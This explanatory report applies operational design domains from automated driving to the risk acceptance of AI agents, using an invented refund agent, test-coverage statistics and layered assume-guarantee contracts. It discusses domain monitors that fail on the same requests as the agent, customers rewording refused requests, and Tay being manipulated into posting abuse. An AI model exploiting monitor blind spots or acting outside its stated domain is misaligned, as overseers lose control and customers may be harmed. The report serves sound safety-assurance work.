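# Operational design domains as a condition for accepting the risk of AI agents

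## Operational design domains, AI agents and risk acceptance

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system and under which they claim its risk is acceptable. The term comes from automated driving. No manufacturer can show that a car drives itself safely on every road and in all weather, so manufacturers state on which roads and in what weather it does, and regulators examine that narrower claim. Makers of automated ships, trains and farm robots also use the term, and researchers have proposed it for AI systems in general.

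An enterprise that wants to use an AI agent has a similar problem. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, usually by calling software tools. Nobody can show that an agent will behave acceptably on every possible request. A manager may still be able to accept its risk for a particular range of requests, tasks and tools, provided that someone has written down that range and tested the agent across it, and that something keeps the agent within it.

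### What the driving definition covers

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces the definition from the 2018 edition, which describes the domain as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". A note gives as examples limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French transport ministry paper, traces the SAE wording to a 2016 US Department of Transportation definition, which already named roadway types, speed range and weather.

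The word "designed" in the definition means that engineers decide what the domain covers, so a car that gets through a snowstorm unharmed may have been outside its domain the whole way. The definition also applies to features, so one car can have several domains, such as one for its motorway pilot and another for automated parking.

*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a University of York safety programme, gives two kinds of reason for limiting the operational design domain. Some limits come from what the car can perceive, because low sun shining into a camera at an angle can spoil the picture. Others come from what the car can physically do, since water or ice on the road lengthens its stopping distance. The description should include any condition that could affect safe behaviour, because a condition that nobody wrote down may never enter the safety work.

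To avoid forgetting conditions, engineers work from taxonomies, which are ordered lists of attributes. The two main standards are PAS 1883, from BSI, and the international ISO 34503. Both sort the attributes into three top groups:

- *Scenery* covers what stays in place: the kind of road, its lanes and surface, junctions, bridges and tunnels, roadworks, and special zones such as school areas.
- *Environmental conditions* are weather, light, particles in the air such as smoke or dust, and also connectivity, meaning whether the car has a data link or a positioning signal.
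- *Dynamic elements* are the other traffic and the car's own motion, above all its speed.

According to *Road Vehicles*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for ISO 34503, the standard applies mainly to SAE levels 3 and 4. A level 3 car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 car doesn't need that person while it stays within its domain, and a level 5 car would have an unlimited domain.

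Hawkins describes another taxonomy, from the University of Waterloo, that has a top-level category for animals and divides atmospheric conditions as finely as types of cloud cover. He warns that such detail can make a description unmanageable, and that no taxonomy guarantees completeness. He advises starting with coarse attributes and refining those to which the vehicle proves sensitive.

ASAM, a standards association for vehicle testing, gives a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions as a possible domain for a car's motorway pilot. The table adds some illustrative conditions and compares two trips in the same car against them.

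| Group | Written condition | Motorway, clear afternoon | City street, evening snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Divided motorway with visible lane markings | Met | Not met: two-way street, markings under snow |
| Environmental conditions | Dry road, daylight | Met | Not met: snow, dusk |
| Dynamic elements | Motor vehicles only, speed up to 110 km/h | Met | Not met: cyclists and people on foot |

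All the conditions must be met at once. Snow on the motorway would put the car outside its domain, and so would a dry city street at noon. The manufacturer's safety claim applies only inside the domain, even though the car's sensors and software are the same elsewhere. A different system might cover the city street, such as ASAM's other example, a slow shuttle that keeps to fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists.

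### At the edge of the domain

Defining an operational design domain does not keep a car inside it, as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 showed. Hawkins therefore wants a manufacturer to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A manufacturer that cannot show enough safety inside the domain may have to restrict it further, so the boundary depends partly on the evidence of safety.

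A *domain exit* is the moment when a vehicle's situation stops meeting the conditions. It can happen because the car moves, as when the motorway ends, or because its surroundings change while it stays on the same road, as when fog comes down. A map gives warning of the first kind, but there may be very little warning of the second.

The system then performs its *fallback*. It may ask a person to take over, or it may bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving that gets the car there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation, which the Commission has since amended, also allowed milder responses than stopping at a domain boundary, such as temporarily lowering the maximum speed or getting help from a remote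 operator.

The risk in a "minimal risk condition" is minimal only relative to the alternatives. A car that has stopped in a live motorway lane is stable, but a lorry could still hit it from behind. An engineer has to compare the danger of stopping there with the danger of driving another few hundred metres to a lay-by, and which is safer depends on why the car left its operational design domain.

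### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, in which governments agree common rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation has the same technical requirements, but countries have to write it into their own law.

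As of early December 2026, neither text binds manufacturers directly. Under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it would enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month, which is too short for this procedure. For the Global Technical Regulation, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, explains that each signatory is expected to start its own national process but may decide not to adopt the text.

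The manufacturer must describe the domain. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's reading of the draft before the vote, the description must cover geographic limits, the type and condition of roads and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. These items are close to the three groups in the taxonomies. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that summarises the UN working papers, lists the description of the domain among the work items for a second phase of drafting, so the drafters have not finished with it.

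Inside its domain, according to AUTOCRYPT, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The driving rules are qualitative. Sidley quotes one from the draft, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and finds no numerical performance thresholds. The draft relies mainly on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service more than on pass/fail tests.

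A safety case without fixed thresholds could become an exercise in persuasion, and the provisions on testing are the main guard against that. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes these provisions. Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it has an interest in reading them strictly, but the quoted words are fairly clear. Manufacturers must explain how their choice of test scenarios gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and must state the method, metrics and targets they used to judge this. The scenarios must include some in which the system has to begin a fallback. Many uneventful miles in the middle of the domain would not meet these requirements.

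The regulations distinguish two kinds of driving feature by how they behave at the edge of the domain. One kind relies on a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, and the system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must reach a *mitigated* risk condition, the UN texts' term for much the same state as the minimal risk condition. The other kind has no fallback user and must reach that condition unaided. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance that will accompany the rules, states that the standard is no easier for this second kind. After a domain exit, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place and within the traffic rules.

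How and where the car should stop is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but how it does so may vary with the situation. In September 2026 Canada proposed listing the lane, the hard shoulder and a parking space as possible places to stop, and a British paper from the same month, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, still listed the definition of the condition as an open question. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group asked for a clearer rule that a car should stop itself when too little time remains for a safe handover, because a person who is unprepared to take the wheel is a poor fallback.

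### Agents, and what it means to accept their risk

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model receives a request, instructions and a list of tools it may use, such as a search of the order database or a payment function. It produces a call to one of these tools, and ordinary software executes the call and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops it. Because an agent can act through its tools, it may send money to the wrong person if it misreads a request, whereas a chatbot would just give a bad answer.

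Before such a system goes into use, someone in the enterprise has to accept its risk. *Risk acceptance* is a decision by a named person or body that the risk remaining after safeguards, such as a cap on payments and a human check of the larger ones, is low enough to put the system into use. The decision may be made by the head of the department that wants the agent or by a risk committee. Either can also refuse, ask for more safeguards or agree to a narrower use.

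Accepting the risk of an AI agent differs from approving a car in ways that, if anything, make a written domain more useful to the enterprise. In countries with type approval, an outside authority examines the manufacturer's case. With an agent, the organisation that accepts the risk is often the one that expects to profit, and some of the harm may fall on customers who had no part in the decision. The enterprise also has no ready-made benchmark like the competent human driver, so it has to choose one, perhaps the error rate of the staff who do the job now. That comparison means little until someone has specified which part of the job the agent will do.

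The following sections use the example of a refund agent at an invented retailer. Customers write to the agent in a chat window, and it looks up their orders and may refund up to €100 for an item delivered in the past 30 days. Human staff handle everything else. All figures about the agent are invented.

Part of the refund agent's domain resembles the car's, because a few lines of code can check an item's price and delivery date in a database against the limits of €100 and 30 days. The rest depends on what the customer wants. A customer who writes, "The jacket's too small for my son, what can you do for me?" may want a refund, a larger jacket or a discount. Another may demand a "refund" for a day spent waiting in for the courier, but this is a claim for compensation, which the staff should handle.

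Engineers can state a limit on rain in millimetres per hour and check the car's sensor against a rain gauge, and they can look up the type of road on a map. Some driving conditions are harder to judge, since a camera can mistake wet asphalt for ice and "visible lane markings" is open to interpretation. But no instrument measures the purpose of a sentence. An interpretation can only be checked against another, made by a person or a second model, and two careful readers of the jacket message could reasonably disagree. Unlike the weather, a customer can also adapt to a limit by rewording a request that the agent has turned away.

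## Why a risk figure holds only inside a stated domain

Because it is hard to judge what a customer wants, the retailer might prefer to do without a domain. The company that built the underlying language model has presumably tested it on thousands of awkward and harmful requests. If those tests gave a risk figure for the model, the retailer could decide by comparing that figure with the risk it is willing to bear.

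### The risk of a model and the risk of a use

A general model has no such figure, as Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Trail of Bits, 2023). Her argument rests on the difference between a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk, which also includes the likelihood and severity of that harm. Nobody can estimate likelihood or severity without knowing what the system is for. A model that gets a date wrong does little damage in a summary of a novel, but in the refund agent the same mistake can cost a customer money. A general model has so many possible uses that Khlaaf calls the evaluation of its risk "intractable" unless someone has stated the use.

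She compares this with aircraft type certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard procedure for approving vehicles in general. She considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first learn how to test a general model on every conceivable task. She argues that they should assess each intended use separately, even when two uses share a hazard, because the source of the harm and its consequences may differ. She proposes describing each use with an operational design domain for AI, which has its own list of attributes.

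The comparison is a little generous to AI, because a manufacturer designs an aircraft for the use that the regulator examines, whereas the retailer buys a model designed for no particular use. The retailer can instead assess the agent it builds from that model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, accordingly attaches a reliability claim to a deployment, meaning a particular model version with its configuration, tools, access rights, hosting and accountable owner at a particular time. An agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. The vendor's test results can still serve as evidence, but they cannot show what the retailer's configuration allows the agent to do.

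Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even a harm rate measured on the bare model depends partly on how the testers tried to elicit harm, how they scored the answers, which threats they had in mind and how they sampled. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Military testers face a similar problem, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that a first claim could require them to specify a bounded mission for the agent.

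### Which hazards an assessor can foresee

A stated use helps assessors know which harms to look for before they run any tests. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that assessors can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings, whereas for a general-purpose system they would have to consider everything anyone might ask of it, everywhere it might be used.

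Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, among other things, imagining a person doing the same job badly or maliciously. This works rather well for the refund agent. A careless clerk might refund the wrong order or pay twice. A dishonest clerk might pay out to friends, and a gullible one might give a customer's address to a stranger with a convincing story. Their own example is Tay, a Twitter bot that Microsoft designed to learn from the people who chatted with it. Within a day, malicious users had taught it to post racist abuse, a hazard they think Microsoft should have anticipated.

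Limiting a system to a specific function can also remove hazards. A medical advice system does not need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, and if its builders make that impossible, assessors have one fewer class of harm to consider. Similarly, the refund agent does not need to write software or give medical advice.

A stated domain makes the search for hazards manageable, but it does not guarantee that assessors will find every one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied a systematic method of hazard analysis to two systems with well-defined functions: a prescription drug monitoring system and face recognition in criminal justice. In both, they found previously unrecognised hazards that arose from the way people and institutions used the system.

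Khlaaf's framework multiplies the severity of each hazard by its probability, but she puts estimating those probabilities outside the scope of her paper. She notes that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot work out its failure rate from the design. The retailer will have to estimate the probabilities mainly from tests.

### What a clean test record shows

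Suppose the retailer's engineers run the agent on 3,000 test requests from inside its domain and find no harmful outcome. The true harm rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have turned up. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean record in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The engineers look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

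(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Statisticians therefore call it the rule of three. With 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that an evaluator needs about 2,995 clean tests to rule out a harm rate of 0.1% at this confidence level.

The "95% confidence" in such a bound means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a record this clean would occur at most about one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

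Short records are weak evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when an agent should act without approval, criticises a threshold of ten clean approvals as chosen rather than derived. By the exact formula, ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%. Even a low bound on the failure rate allows failures to become likely over many requests. If the refund agent's harm rate were 0.1%, it would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one harmful outcome in its first 1,000 requests.

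The rule depends on how the engineers obtained the tests. If they wrote 300 templates and made ten variants of each, an agent that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well, so the variants add less information than separate requests would. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,580 independent tests, and the bound rises to 0.19%. Kaur describes this correction as a first-order approximation.

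The tests must also resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to draw them at random from the *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of request occurs in practice, and warn that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Kaur gives an extreme case in which one kind of request hardly ever appears in the tests but makes up nearly all real traffic. If the agent fails on that kind, it may have a spotless test record even though its real harm rate is close to 100%. A clean result on one mix of requests therefore sets no upper limit on the harm rate for another mix unless there is some reason to connect the two.

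A pilot with human approval would provide realistic requests, but if staff checked each refund and stopped the bad ones, the clean record would partly be evidence about the staff. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes this point about code agents, noting that trials under review bound the failure rate with review in place, while the operator needs to know the rate without it.

Customers may also try again after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record of no successes implies when an agent can attempt a dangerous task many times. In its example, the task has four steps, and evaluators test the agent ten times at each step without success. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts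 at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only ten attempts.

With the refund agent, the customer makes the attempts instead, but the same arithmetic applies. A customer who can return to the same chat and build on an earlier concession is closer to the second case than to the first. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that success is never more likely in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. They call this a transport assumption, and the test itself does not check it.

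### Adding the requests from outside the domain

If all these conditions hold, the retailer has a bound on the harm rate inside the domain. Its customers will also send *out-of-domain requests*, which fall outside the written domain and may or may not be harmful. A *domain monitor* is any mechanism that judges during use whether a request or a step is inside the domain. The retailer's monitor catches some out-of-domain requests and triggers the fallback, which hands the customer over to staff. Its *miss rate* is the share of out-of-domain requests that it lets through.

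The total risk R, meaning the probability that a request ends in a harmful outcome, then depends on five quantities:

- q is the share of all requests that are out of domain.
- m is the miss rate.
- r_in is the harm rate for requests inside the domain.
- r_out is the harm rate for out-of-domain requests that the monitor misses, so that the agent handles them.
- r_fb is the harm rate after a fallback.

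R = (1 − q)·r_in + q·m·r_out + q·(1 − m)·r_fb

Suppose the refund agent's r_in is at its bound of 0.1%, 4% of requests are out of domain, the monitor misses 20% of those, and the fallback never causes harm. Requests inside the domain contribute 96% of 0.1%, or 0.096%, to R. Missed requests are 20% of 4%, or 0.8% of all traffic. If the agent does harm in 5% of them, they add 0.04%, so R is at most 0.136%.

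The 5% may have no evidence behind it, because the engineers tested the agent only inside its domain. In that case the only safe value for r_out is 100%, and the bound on R becomes 0.896%. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from requests that nobody tested. The table shows what would change the bound. Every figure is invented, and the last four rows assume that nothing is known about r_out.

| Case | From inside the domain | From missed requests | R is at most |
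|---|---|---|---|
| r_out is 5% | 0.096% | 0.040% | 0.136% |
| r_out unknown | 0.096% | 0.800% | 0.896% |
| 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000 | 0.010% | 0.800% | 0.810% |
| Miss rate of 2% instead of 20% | 0.096% | 0.080% | 0.176% |
| No monitor at all | 0.096% | 4.000% | 4.096% |

Ten times as much testing inside the domain barely lowers the bound, while a monitor that misses a tenth as many out-of-domain requests cuts it by four-fifths. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) contains a similar calculation for ordinary software. When engineers have proved a program correct except in one remaining region, its failure probability is the share of runs that fall in that region times the failure rate there. If the share alone is below the tolerable failure rate, they need no further tests. For the refund agent, the corresponding share is q·m, the 0.8% of traffic that is out of domain and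 missed by the monitor. A retailer that tolerated a total risk of 1% could accept the agent without knowing anything about r_out. If it tolerated only 0.2%, it would need a miss rate of 2.6% or less, or evidence about how the agent handles the requests the monitor misses.

Such evidence has to be specifically about the requests the monitor misses. Suppose the engineers switch off the monitor, test the agent on all sorts of out-of-domain requests, and find harm in 5% of them. The requests the monitor misses may also be the ones the agent is most likely to mishandle, especially if both use the same language model. In the worst case, all the requests that lead to harm are among the fifth that the monitor misses. The harm rate for missed requests would then be 25%, and R could be as high as 0.296%.

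The other inputs are also estimates. If the 20% miss rate came from a trial in which 20 of 100 out-of-domain requests got through, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 13% and 29%. If the share of out-of-domain requests doubled to 8%, the bound with r_out unknown would rise to about 1.7% without any change to the agent. The assumption that the fallback is harmless is optimistic. If staff mishandled 1% of the requests they took over, perhaps by paying fraudulent compensation claims, this would add 0.032 percentage points to the risk.

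The formula also leaves out false alarms, the in-domain requests that the monitor wrongly stops. If the fallback is harmless, false alarms can only lower R, though they take up staff time and annoy customers. The formula also counts harmful outcomes without weighing them by severity, which Khlaaf's definition of risk includes. Inside the domain, a wrong refund costs at most €100. The harm has no such cap when an out-of-domain request leads the agent to reveal a customer's address, so the percentage may understate the untested share of the risk.

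### Guarantees that lapse with their assumptions

Computer scientists call this kind of claim an *assume-guarantee contract*. It pairs an assumption about a component's inputs or surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behaviour, and the guarantee applies only when the assumption holds. For the refund agent, the assumption is that the request lies inside the domain, and the guarantee is that the agent causes harm in at most 0.1% of cases. A harmful reply to a compensation claim would not contradict that guarantee, because such claims lie outside the domain.

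Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply probabilistic contracts to agents built on language models. Their example is a robot in a care home, which a caregiver asks to visit three residents. Three layers of checks follow one another:

- The *user layer* checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions, the home's policies and ethical rules before the robot observes anything.
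- The *operational layer* uses sensor data to check whether the surroundings are inside the operational design domain.
- The *functional layer* controls the movements, so that the robot doesn't collide with anyone or press too hard.

Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before it. When one of the rooms turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, the operational layer blocks the robot's visit. If the robot entered anyway, the guarantee against collisions would no longer hold, however well the robot could steer. Hsu and colleagues apply the same rule to financial agents, whose reliability claim ceases to hold once the agent crosses any part of its stated boundary.

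To combine the layers, let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. If these three numbers are all that an assessor knows, the probability that the whole system is safe is at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

or zero, if the sum is negative. This is the worst case, in which the layers never fail on the same occasion and their failure probabilities simply add up. An assessor who also knows how each layer performs after the earlier ones have succeeded can use the chain rule of probability:

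P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both. The chain rule is exact and does not require the layers to be independent. With illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92% for the user, operational and functional layers, the first formula gives at least 77%. If the operational and functional values rise to 94% and 96% for plans that have passed the earlier checks, the chain rule gives 85.7%. Improving the other layers only partly makes up for a weak one. If the operational layer drops to 75%, the first bound falls to 62%, and raising both of the others to 99% brings it back only to 73%.

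Bensalem and colleagues give two further formulas. One is also exact and subtracts from 1 the probability that at least one layer fails. The other starts from the first bound and adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. They present it as a better lower bound, but it is really an upper one, because it omits the correction for all three failing at once. In their own example it gives 83.0% where the exact formula gives 82.6%, so nobody should use it as a safety floor. (The two exact formulas disagree in the example as well, at 82.6% and 85.7%, because the illustrative inputs do not fit together.)

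The refund agent's risk follows from the same rule. Under the contract alone, the probability that a request is inside the domain and the agent handles it without harm is at least 0.96 × 0.999, or 95.904%. The monitor catches and safely hands over another 3.2% of requests, which raises the total to 99.104% and leaves the 0.896% risk found above.

These probabilities are hard to estimate reliably when a language model is involved. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent trials, but each step of a task depends on what came before, and the same instruction can produce a different plan the next time. Bensalem and colleagues find that none of the available substitutes deals with all the difficulties at once. Each layer's estimate also has a margin of error, and the margins accumulate as the layers combine. If the vendor replaces the model, the structure of the contracts still holds,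 but engineers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs.

Several layers may also rely on the same language model and fail together. For the care-home robot, a calculation that assumes independence then overestimates the risk, because all three guarantees have to hold and failures that coincide affect fewer occasions than failures that happen separately. For the refund agent, the same assumption underestimates the risk. The monitor is there to keep requests away from an agent that might mishandle them, but when both misread the same message, the monitor fails on a request that the agent also mishandles.

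The all-or-nothing lapse of the guarantee may also seem too strict, since a €101 refund is hardly more dangerous than a €100 one. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the assumption is violated. They acknowledge that, although distance can be measured for money and time, nobody has yet found a suitable measure for the meanings that language models deal in. An engineer therefore cannot yet say how far a compensation claim is from a refund.

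### Whether a capable enough model needs a domain

One objection is that the need for a stated domain reflects the weaknesses of earlier models. A sufficiently capable general model would recognise a compensation claim and either handle it sensibly or pass it to the staff unprompted, so the retailer would gain little from writing down a domain and enforcing it.

In the formula, this would mean that r_out is about as low as r_in, so missed requests would do no more harm than any others and the miss rate would hardly matter. This may well be true of some agents, and it should become more common as models improve. But it depends on how a particular agent handles particular requests, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim about r_in. Another 3,000 independent tests without harm, drawn from the out-of-domain requests that customers send and the monitor misses, would bound r_out at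 0.1%. To sample those requests, someone would first have to describe them, and once the retailer had tested them, it could add them to the domain. On this view, a more capable model is a reason to widen the domain rather than drop it.

The objector might still want a figure that holds for any use of the model. That would require a separate bound for each kind of request, because an average over many kinds could understate the risk for a user who mostly sends the kind the model handles worst. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 kinds. To bound the harm rate at 0.1% for every one of them, with 95% confidence in all the bounds together, testers would need about 9,900 harm-free tests of each kind, or nearly 10 million in total. The list of kinds would also have to be complete, and a complete list would itself be a very long description of a domain.

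Ruling out rare and serious harms takes still more tests. By Kaur's calculation, ruling out a harm rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives a figure of three billion for a rate of one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby expect minor failures to become less frequent as models improve, but see little reason to think that serious ones will decline much. This is a judgement from mid-2025, not a measurement, and it may not hold for newer models.

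The safety researcher Philip Koopman gives an example that does not depend on how good the models are. In it, one system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both systems fail seriously about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system will have seen practically all of its faults and could have fixed them, while the developers of the second will have seen about 1%. A long run of improvements is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one knows which kind of system it is.

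Assessors combine a feasible amount of testing with a detailed understanding of the design to certify an airliner without first flying it for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, without any other information, n hours of failure-free running give only about even odds of another n hours without failure. If assessors are already 95% confident, from their knowledge of the design, that the system has no faults, the same n hours make another 10n likely to pass without failure. Someone arguing for accepting a model without a stated domain could try to supply such knowledge by explaining why the model's internal workings rule out certain failures. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, and high scores on difficult tasks do not provide such knowledge.

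Even a more capable model would lack some of the information it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a model asked to rewrite a text. It may be helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist, and the text may not reveal which. The refund agent has a similar problem with the customer who waited in all day for the courier. The retailer has to decide whether a chat agent may settle such claims, and for how much. Until it does, a tester cannot tell whether paying that customer €40 is good service or a harmful outcome.

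## Writing down an agent's domain

The retailer writes its decision about compensation claims as one line in a record of the refund agent's domain. The record is usable if people who didn't help write it can read a message from the chat log and mostly agree on whether it falls inside the domain.

Requirements engineers call a rule verifiable when someone can prove from a system's actions whether it followed the rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 research benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents and found that 85% had no verifiable rules. In 61% there were no rules at all, and another 24% gave only goals, such as not fulfilling "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". One verifiable rule required an airline's agent to turn customers away if they had already flown part of the trip.

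Some researchers may leave a benchmark's rules vague to test a model's common sense, but the same vagueness in a domain record would leave a manager unsure what risk the company was accepting. All the benchmarks with verifiable rules tested agents with a fixed job and a limited set of tools. Verifiable rules therefore seem achievable for the refund agent, but less so for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

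### What the record should cover

Khlaaf proposes five categories for AI systems, in place of the roads, weather and traffic of the driving taxonomies:

- *Application* is the field of use, such as finance, health or law.
- *Users and agents* are the people involved, from the customer to the workers who labelled the training data. ("Agents" here means people.) Khlaaf also lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because companies often add a person to a system without specifying what that person is for.
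- *Vector* is the part of the system through which harm arises or an attack enters, such as the training data, the input, the model's parameters or the user interface.
- *Protected characteristics* include age, disability, race, religion and language.
- *Assets* are what the organisation could lose, such as money, data or computing power.

Khlaaf uses the categories as columns in a table of hazards, and assessors consider what could go wrong in each combination. In one of her examples, a classifier for skin cancer misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data contained too few such cases. The row for this hazard lists health, the end user, training data, race and data. A row for the refund agent might describe a customer with dyslexia whose spelling leads the agent to reject a valid request. It would list the input as the vector, disability as the protected characteristic and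 money as the asset.

These categories are good for finding hazards, but most of them are not conditions like "dry road". "Disability", for example, is not something a request can meet or fail. Someone still has to turn each hazard into a limit, a test or a safeguard.

For an agent, the most useful categories in Khlaaf's 2023 list are application, users, assets and the input part of the vector category. Much of the rest of the vector category was made for people who build models. A retailer that rents a model cannot inspect its training data or parameters, so it can do little more than record the version. The list also has no category for what an agent is allowed to do. It includes tools and money only as assets to protect, but the refund agent can also spend the money.

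Protected characteristics matter for agents too, mainly for checking whether the other limits exclude particular groups. Even a seemingly technical limit, such as restricting the refund agent to German and English, shuts some customers out, and the retailer has to make sure that its staff serve them as well as the agent would. A limit to "clearly written requests" would be worse, because it would improve the test results partly by excluding people who find writing difficult.

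The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, starts from the agent's powers. It introduces an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which records what one agent may do in one workflow. The retailer would need a second profile if it also used the agent to answer suppliers. The table lists the profile's seven sections, with invented entries for the refund agent.

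| Section | What the company records | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's role, its boundaries and a named owner | Refunds for small purchases; owned by the head of customer service |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, kinds of data, languages, jurisdictions | Web chat and order database; German and English |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions; who must approve serious ones | Refunds above €50 only after the carrier has scanned the return parcel |
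| D. Controls and enforcement | How the technical system holds the agent to its limits | The payment function rejects any amount above €100 |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests for release and for any increase in authority | 3,000 test requests from inside the domain |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens in use, and every change | A weekly count of wrong refunds |
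| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, and when they will review it | Review every six months |

Sections A to C describe the domain, and the other four record how the company enforces, tests, monitors and approves it. Because all this is in one document, a manager who raises the limit in section C can see which control in D and which tests in E no longer match.

The World Economic Forum attaches a completion test to each section. Section D's test, for example, requires a technical enforcement point for every limit in Section C, and no critical limit may depend solely on oversight by AI. The line on compensation claims makes this test hard to meet, because only something that interprets language can recognise such a claim. The retailer could meet it by adding an exact limit to the payment function, so that if the agent mistakes a claim for a refund request, it can still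 pay no more than the price of a delivered item, and only to the original card.

Other completion tests are easier to pass without achieving much. Section A is complete once the company has formally approved the agent's mission, boundaries and named owner, and the events that require a person to step in. A mission to "handle routine refund queries" could get that approval even if testers disagreed about what counted as routine, so the company should also check verifiability. The Forum developed the profile from workshops and interviews and calls it an early contribution to a standard, so the case for it rests on its reasoning rather than measured results.

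### How much detail to include

The retailer still has to decide how much detail to put under each heading. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) approach this by developing three descriptions together. The *autonomous capabilities* are what the system does without a person. The *operational domain model* describes the surroundings in which it does this. The *operating scenarios* describe events that may occur there, such as a robot and a person approaching the same blind corner from opposite sides.

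Too little detail in the domain model can hide a danger. If the model for an office robot just lists "doors", people may not notice that some are translucent and that the robot's laser sensor cannot detect those. With too much detail, there are too many combinations to analyse.

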